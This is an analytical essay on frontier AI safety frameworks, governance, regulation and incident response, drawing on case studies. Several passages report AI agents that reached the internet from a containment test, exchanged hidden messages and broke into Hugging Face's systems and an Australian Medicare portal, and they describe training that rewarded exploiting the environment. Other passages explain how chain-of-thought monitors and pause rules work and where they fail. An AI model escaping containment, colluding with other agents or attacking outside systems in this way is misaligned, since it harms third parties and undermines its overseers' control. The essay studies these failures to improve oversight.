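On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that a few employees stealing a model would add little to this particular danger, which came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may be right, but the argument is less convincing because Anthropic was about to have to meet the standard itself.

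The "cannot rule out" trigger also depends on affordable safeguards. Anthropic found ASL-3 feasible at a reasonable cost, but at a higher level, where safeguards might not exist yet, the same rule would have required it to stop.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. The recommendations are stricter, and the company says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

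A promise to delay survives in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research itself.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon follow | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
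| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that strong argument | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Competition creates the most pressure to continue in the third situation. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in that case too and would "strongly consider" doing so. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models' risks with those of other companies' models, the decision needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of the board.

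Anthropic's main reason was that overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also cited the ambiguity of its tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could provide alone, such as a security standard against the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

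GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concluded that it was better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it would not keep. It added that the effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the policy and how other companies reacted.

Critics of this kind of clause worry about that reaction. Two months before the change, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could weaken their standards together. Each could truthfully say that its own model added little risk, even as the total risk rose.

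The disagreement is largely about what a pause by one company would achieve. If rivals are a few weeks behind and would carry on, a pause gains a few weeks. It gains much more if it would persuade a government to act or other companies to join, but a company that has ruled out pausing alone can't have that effect. A public promise also gives employees something to hold managers to. Version 3.0 removed much of that, and the regular reports it introduced describe risks but don't require anyone to stop.

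Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with a threshold that refers to the company's whole research staff or a doubling of the pace of progress. However, Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its newer models, and the new policy has a separate threshold for that risk.

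### The three current texts

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. "Misalignment" means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
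| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Tests | Does not specify deciding tests in advance | Automated tests with preset scores, then expert investigation if needed | "Early warning" tests with alert levels below the main thresholds |
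| Action | Maintain listed protections; publish a risk report every three to six months | Safeguards before release at "High"; safeguards during development at "Critical" | A response plan; a review of remaining risk before release |
| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft the report | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | "The appropriate governance function" |
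| Who can overrule | Board and trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Board can reverse the decision | Not stated |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI says it intends to revise its framework to bring together its safeguards for training and for release.

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because such a model could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of progress and the acceleration looks likely to continue. In July 2026 the company clarified that the second test does not apply if AI is only keeping overall progress steady while other sources of improvement dwindle. In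 that case, Anthropic could depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the second test.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has a "leading" and a "lagging" indicator. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would go through about three generations in three months. The lagging indicator would therefore confirm the problem after much of the time for dealing with it had passed, as capital ratios do with a failing bank. The leading indicator is more useful, provided that OpenAI can recognise such an agent when it has one.

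Google is the only one of the three to set separate alert levels below its main thresholds. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the threshold and draws up a response plan before the model crosses it, which is a sensible way to gain lead time. However, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the threshold, the plan may consist of moving the alert level. That could be justified if the test was poor, but the framework doesn't require a second person to agree to the change.

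OpenAI's framework contains the firmest action. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the framework, so the length of the halt would depend on a later decision about what counts as sufficient. A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* thought the framework was clearer than the previous version and better on misaligned models used inside the company, but complained that it said little about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked and so was not much of a commitment.

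### Who can say no

Anthropic comes closest to naming a risk owner. Its Responsible Scaling Officer is a designated staff member responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, interprets the policy and handles reports of breaches. Employees can report anonymously, and a board member is among those who receive any report about the officer. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

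The policy gives the chief executive and the officer the final decision together, without specifying what happens if they disagree. It also does not name a deputy or prevent the officer from holding another senior job. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, so the person approving releases was also a leader of the research behind them. Combining the roles brings expertise, but also some of the conflict of interest that made mine managers poor judges of when to mine less coal.

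OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the test results and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or advise against going ahead. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. That person can also decide without the group, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, so an adviser who objects too often may not be reappointed. A board committee oversees release decisions and can demand information, and the full board can reverse them.

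This arrangement makes clear who is accountable for a bad release at OpenAI. It also leaves the decision with the person who has the most reasons to want a release. The board can check that decision only if directors learn of a dispute in time to act.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a three-sentence description of its governance structure. The description refers to clearly defined responsibilities and "escalation procedures" but doesn't list any. Employees may have a detailed internal version, but an outsider could not tell from the framework who was responsible for a release.

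Under both OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, a new model that has reached a threshold stays unreleased until someone finds the remaining risk acceptable, so indecision delays the release. The Moura inquiry proposed a similar rule, which would have kept miners out of a sealed mine until an inspector agreed.

The default is weaker once a model is in use. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working, its framework calls for checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. Google may update its risk assessment and send important changes back for review. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. None of these steps requires the company to restrict the model during the investigation. OpenAI's framework allows urgent review by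 the Safety Advisory Group when a severe risk develops quickly, but sets no time limit for that review.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, tried to measure such gaps. They turned standard practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve companies' frameworks on each. They published the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

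Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
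| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Companies lack good methods for estimating the risk from a model that can hide its abilities, but they don't need new research to write down who can stop a release.

The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final go/no-go decision or could veto it. This also weakens escalation, since an employee with a warning needs to know who has the authority to act on it. Every company scored below 25% on defining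 how much risk it would tolerate.

The percentages depend on the researchers' choice of criteria and weights, which follow an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study. They measure what a company has written, which may not reflect how carefully it manages risk. The study also predates Anthropic's and Google's current frameworks. Its individual findings, such as whether a framework names a decision-maker, are more informative than its totals because anyone can check them.

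### What the law requires

Governments have started to turn these voluntary policies into legal duties. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the most specific about roles. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, for managing them, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for independent assurance that it is effective. The executive who does the monitoring must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. Anthropic's own policy does not require this separation.

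A company's public description of these roles can be much less specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the Code, makes one of its companies responsible for compliance in the United States and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for compliance in the EU. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves a release.

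California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe their internal governance but need not name a responsible person. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties on large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

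These laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
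| | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Some of these deadlines are long compared with how quickly software can spread or an attacker can copy a file. They also depend on when the company recognises what has happened. A US nuclear station's 15 minutes run from when the readings are available, but California's 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so a slow investigation also delays the deadline.

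Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. An auditor can hardly test compliance with a commitment to act "as appropriate", because almost any conduct satisfies it.

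Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal compliance, which lets their voluntary policies go further than the law, but breaking a promise in those policies may not break the law. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting the frameworks' minimum content themselves, including who makes decisions and how quickly.

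### A shared trigger

If the main obstacle to a pause is that competitors would continue, the obvious remedy is a trigger that applies to all of them. OpenAI has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

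Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The calculation uses only the probabilities it gave to the words that actually followed:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

Suppose a model gave four correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

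This measure has some clear advantages as a trigger. It is a single number that a company can easily calculate during training, long before a release. It changes gradually, so the company can set an early alert level. Tests of dangerous skills stop being useful once models pass them all, as happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests, but models can nearly always get better at predicting text.

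Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so companies could stay under the limit while their models became more dangerous.

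Some of the technical problems can be solved. Models divide text into pieces of different lengths, which affects their perplexity scores. If a second model gave the same four-word passage the same overall probability but divided it into eight pieces, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the passage no better. Companies could avoid this by measuring per character and using the same secret passages, held by an outside body.

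Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is harder to answer, because it concerns abilities that perplexity does not measure. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of specific dangerous skills and act on whichever reached its limit first. Models would then be less likely to gain dangerous abilities unnoticed through reinforcement learning, but companies would again have to agree on what an ambiguous test result meant.

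## OpenAI in 2026: alerts, pauses and late notification

Three events between June and September 2026 tested OpenAI's plans. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, left one of OpenAI's test environments and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then found it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework. In September it told the Australian government that almost three months earlier another agent had entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI acted fastest on Astra, where it could compare its test results with a published threshold.

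### Three warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that entered its systems were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the most a model could do. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI published the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August.

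| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another | An internal team | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the ExploitGym test | On-call response staff | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
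| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage, and responders found that agents had compromised an internal service | The leaders responsible for detection and response | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it; the tests restarted on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
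| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Staff knew of the incident but not of OpenAI's part in it | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led responders to evidence of OpenAI's role | Security staff, then executives | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face on 20 July |

The three warnings came about 46, 14 and 6 days before the intrusion began. In its account of the earliest one, OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told. Acting then might have changed the model itself, because in May and June OpenAI was training the research model that later drove most of the intrusion. Its investigators found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to that model. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their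 environment, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. By July the model had already learned these behaviours, so stopping a test could only have contained it.

On 27 June the on-call staff correctly concluded that agents in the ExploitGym test were causing the activity and exchanging messages through an internal service. But a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff had an innocent explanation, as mine officials often did for a high gas reading. OpenAI writes that they "advised" against stopping, which leaves it unclear whether they could have stopped the test themselves. No rule seems to have required them to report the alert to more senior staff. Two months later, OpenAI was still developing the severity levels that would make escalation compulsory.

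OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity tests after the 5 July alert, so somebody had the authority to do it. But the leaders in charge did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered, as OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report. A team had seen the board in late May, and on-call staff had traced it only eight days before. To leaders without that history, the incident looked like a security fault that engineers could repair. The engineers fixed the weaknesses they knew about, the tests resumed, and within about a day the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what that person had to be shown first.

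OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it recognised its own role, and told the public the next day. Shutting everything down took longer than deciding to do so. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but it then found another version it had missed and shut that down on 29 July. The right to halt a model is less useful without a complete list of where the model is running.

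### What outsiders could check

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the early warnings "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary published the same day that they "should have". The company says the behaviour was new and did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, so recognising it took expertise from several teams. This is a plausible defence for the message board but a weaker one for the internet access, because the company had set up the environment specifically to prevent it.

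Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the company's monitoring inadequate because it did not learn of the intrusion until a week after it happened.

Forlini also describes the limits of the outside review. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and gave them about 1,300 records of what the agents did and reasoned. They found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 had gone on to take part in the attack. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Their review explains the agents' behaviour well, but it doesn't cover the decisions of May, June and early July, when people could have stopped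 the work, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of those decisions.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Existing law may not have covered the incident. According to The Next Web, the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. In the United States, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

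### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI's remedies add several parts that were missing in June. Severity levels will define which behaviour requires escalation and what response it requires, and they will cover warnings from both employees and software. The company also promised to specify which teams must take part and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Most of these measures were still only planned at the time of the report.

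OpenAI has AI monitors that examine a model's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Under a rule already in use, those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

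The test continued on 27 June because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, someone would have to show that it was safe to continue. As the table shows, both approaches lead to the same decision whenever the facts are clear.

| What responders know after 30 minutes | If they need a reason to stop | If they need a reason to continue |
|---|---|---|
| The alert is real and serious | Stop | Pause |
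| The alert is false | Continue | Continue |
| They cannot tell | Continue | Pause |

The last row matters most because half an hour is often too short to understand what a large group of agents is doing. The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in cost. Suppose a needless pause wastes $50,000 in idle computers and staff time, while letting a real intrusion continue costs $10 million. By the cost-loss rule that forecasters use for floods, pausing is cheaper whenever the probability of a real intrusion is above 0.5% (50,000 ÷ 10,000,000). Responders who still cannot dismiss an alert after investigating for 30 minutes will usually think the probability is higher than that. These figures are invented, but even if a pause cost ten times as much, it would still be the better choice when responders thought there was a one in ten chance of a real intrusion.

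The rule also takes into account how fast agents work. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so a pause should follow within about an hour. Much of the Hugging Face intrusion happened within 13 hours, according to The Next Web. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In July it had such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The calculation probably overstates the monitors' general ability, since OpenAI had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour during the investigation, and unfamiliar misbehaviour would be harder to detect.

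It is less certain that the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June. The staff could not have shown that the alert was false, because they had just confirmed its cause. But the alert came from a network security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of the system that monitors models' reasoning and actions. The rule would also have applied only if someone had classed the alert as one of the most severe. A responder who cannot prove an alert false may be tempted to call it minor, so the severity levels need to be defined as strictly as the time limit.

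Responders who receive a page have clear authority to end the experiment. However, OpenAI writes that they are "expected" to pause, and it pages three teams at once without naming the person who must act if the others hesitate. The company is building software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time, and it eventually wants severe alerts to shut work down without a human decision. Automatic shutdown would remove the risk that each team waits for the others.

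OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The company requires it for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. GPT-5.6 Sol is the released model that also took part in the intrusion.

### Astra: what stopped and what continued

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

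Some outsiders thought that OpenAI had already built such a model. An expert told Fortune (2026) in July that, on a plain reading, the models that attacked Hugging Face met the standard, though the article also noted that the wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not directly say whether they met it. Its technical report later described the incident as proof that agents could successfully attack "hardened production environments", which is close to the second condition. Yet OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical, so it never gave the research model that label. It did stop all training and use of that model on 25 July, which had much the same practical effect. The missing label still matters because the framework's requirements depend on it, and a company that can respond without applying it can also choose how far to go.

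The pauses that summer had two causes, the intrusion and the Astra results, and OpenAI's posts often describe them together.

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused immediately after the intrusion; OpenAI restored a more limited form fairly quickly and reviewed each workload separately |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks |
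| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Paused from 7 August; a significant amount was still on hold on 18 August |
| Astra training and tests that did meet them | Continued |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued under stricter controls after the two-week pause, but some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |

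OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure environments first, so the restrictions fell more heavily on work that would make models more capable. The pause was only partial, although the framework's rule for Critical models might suggest a full halt in development. OpenAI announced its stricter controls together with its conclusion about Astra, so work that already met them could continue from the first day. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, but that summer both Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

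OpenAI reported that the pause caused great expense and delays to its research. Its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said in August that the company was "very far" from having everything running normally, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI imposed the controls more than three weeks before it had enough evidence to say that Astra had definitely crossed the threshold, so a rule requiring proof would have delayed them by that long.

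That confirmation came on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had restarted its large training run, for future versions of Astra, four days earlier. It now judged the safeguards sufficient for release, but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. It did not say who had approved the restart. Part of the evidence was a new test built from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. In tests designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left the remaining 8.5% to other layers of protection.

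OpenAI's monitors also stop customers' tasks that may be unauthorised, after which some users can review the action and continue. The company warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Not every later version tested as well. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Shelving GPT-6.1 is stronger evidence than the August pauses that a failed test can stop a release at OpenAI, because the company gave up a planned release date and the model had not caused a recent intrusion that OpenAI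 had to explain.

### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the records of billions of past agent runs for other misbehaviour. It found that in June an agent researching public spending on medicines had entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor.

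The government dates the breach to 18 June, 84 days before OpenAI's email of 10 September. In Australian time, it happened early on 19 June, 83 days before the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the documents tabled in parliament, which show what happened in between.

| Period | Length | Who knew | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days | Apparently nobody | Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had noticed the breach |
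| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI was checking the facts, by its own account |
| 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours | OpenAI | The email lay unread in a Services Australia inbox |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Services Australia, the national cyber security centre and, at some point, the responsible minister | The news had not yet reached the prime minister's office or the national cyber security coordinator |

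OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A review of billions of runs probably produced many cases to check at once, but OpenAI could have told Services Australia what it suspected and continued checking. It had told Hugging Face within a day of finding evidence. Hugging Face was already looking for an intruder, whereas Services Australia did not know there was anything to look for and depended entirely on OpenAI.

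OpenAI also had an opportunity to raise the breach in person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach weeks earlier, but it is unclear whether Altman knew of it by then. A rule requiring staff to report any entry into a government's systems to a named executive would have settled the question.

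OpenAI instead wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for members of the public who find security flaws. The company described a "security vulnerability", mentioned that one of its models had found and used the flaw, and offered a briefing. Agency staff handled the message like any other tip. On 14 September, the agency's head of information security alerted other executives to a potential vulnerability. An email to the national cyber security centre, headed as notice of an intrusion by an AI agent, would have been harder to treat as routine.

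Services Australia's procedures also had gaps. Staff checked the inbox in a "daily sweep", yet an email that arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday went unnoticed until 2:12 p.m. on Friday. The agency has a round-the-clock security operations centre, but the inbox evidently did not feed into it. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it to the cyber security centre. The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it four days later, nine days after the email arrived. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

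Services Australia was also in a weak position to complain about slow reporting. A federal audit found that the agency had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 days or more after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. In September 2023 its internal auditors recommended a central register of suspected breaches. The agency declared their recommendations closed the following month, but the federal auditors had not verified that it had carried them out.

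### The Australian review

OpenAI accepted much of the criticism. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the response had not been good enough, according to ABC Color's *Australia alerta de una amenaza cibernética sin precedentes* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

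The government ordered a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, with legislation due in 2027. The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is that the government "consider" making it mandatory within a time limit. In separate recommendations, the review suggests protecting companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses, which would reduce the incentive to keep investigating without disclosing them, and exploring a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

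The prime minister's department ran the review with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose own conduct was part of what happened. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review remains unpublished and that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Marles said the review showed that Australia's cybersecurity protections were "really good", but the public cannot judge whether it examined the inbox and the nine days as closely as it examined OpenAI.

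The proposed reporting duty could copy an Australian law that gives companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI recorded the breach, the notice would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the email. The limit would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, when it did not know what its agent had done. Shortening that period requires monitoring agents while they run, and a 72-hour limit could give a company a reason to look less carefully for breaches. The government also needs to decide who receives the notice. Its national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, are to specify how a company must report an incident, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.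 The standards will save little time unless somebody is on duty to read the report when it arrives.

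## Experiments on named roles and preset actions

Inquiries work backwards from a disaster. They can establish that a hazard had no owner, but they rarely look at organisations with the same gap where nothing went wrong, and they cannot rerun events with a named owner or a written trigger in place. Experiments can compare what happens with and without these measures. The studies below tested students, AI agents, hospital wards and flood-prone households, and each covers only some of the steps from hazard to action.

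### Helping when others are present

When several people could deal with a problem, each may feel less responsible for it, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested this on students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom with what they believed were other students. The voices were recordings. One belonged to a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. The researchers mainly varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

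| Other listeners | Students tested | Reported it before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Students who had not reported the seizure within three minutes never did. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help.

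For the victim, what matters is whether anyone helps. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, and they act independently, then:

chance that at least one helps = 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

The victim's chance of getting help before the voice cut out was about the same in every group: 85% with one listener, 86% with two who were each 62% likely to help, and 84% with five who were each 31% likely. But diffusion of responsibility delayed help. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five listeners had no chance. Such delays matter most for hazards with a short lead time.

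The groups were small, and 20 of 65 students said afterwards that it had occurred to them that the event might be fake. The experiment also showed a problem but did not test the remedy, because no group had a member whose job was to respond.

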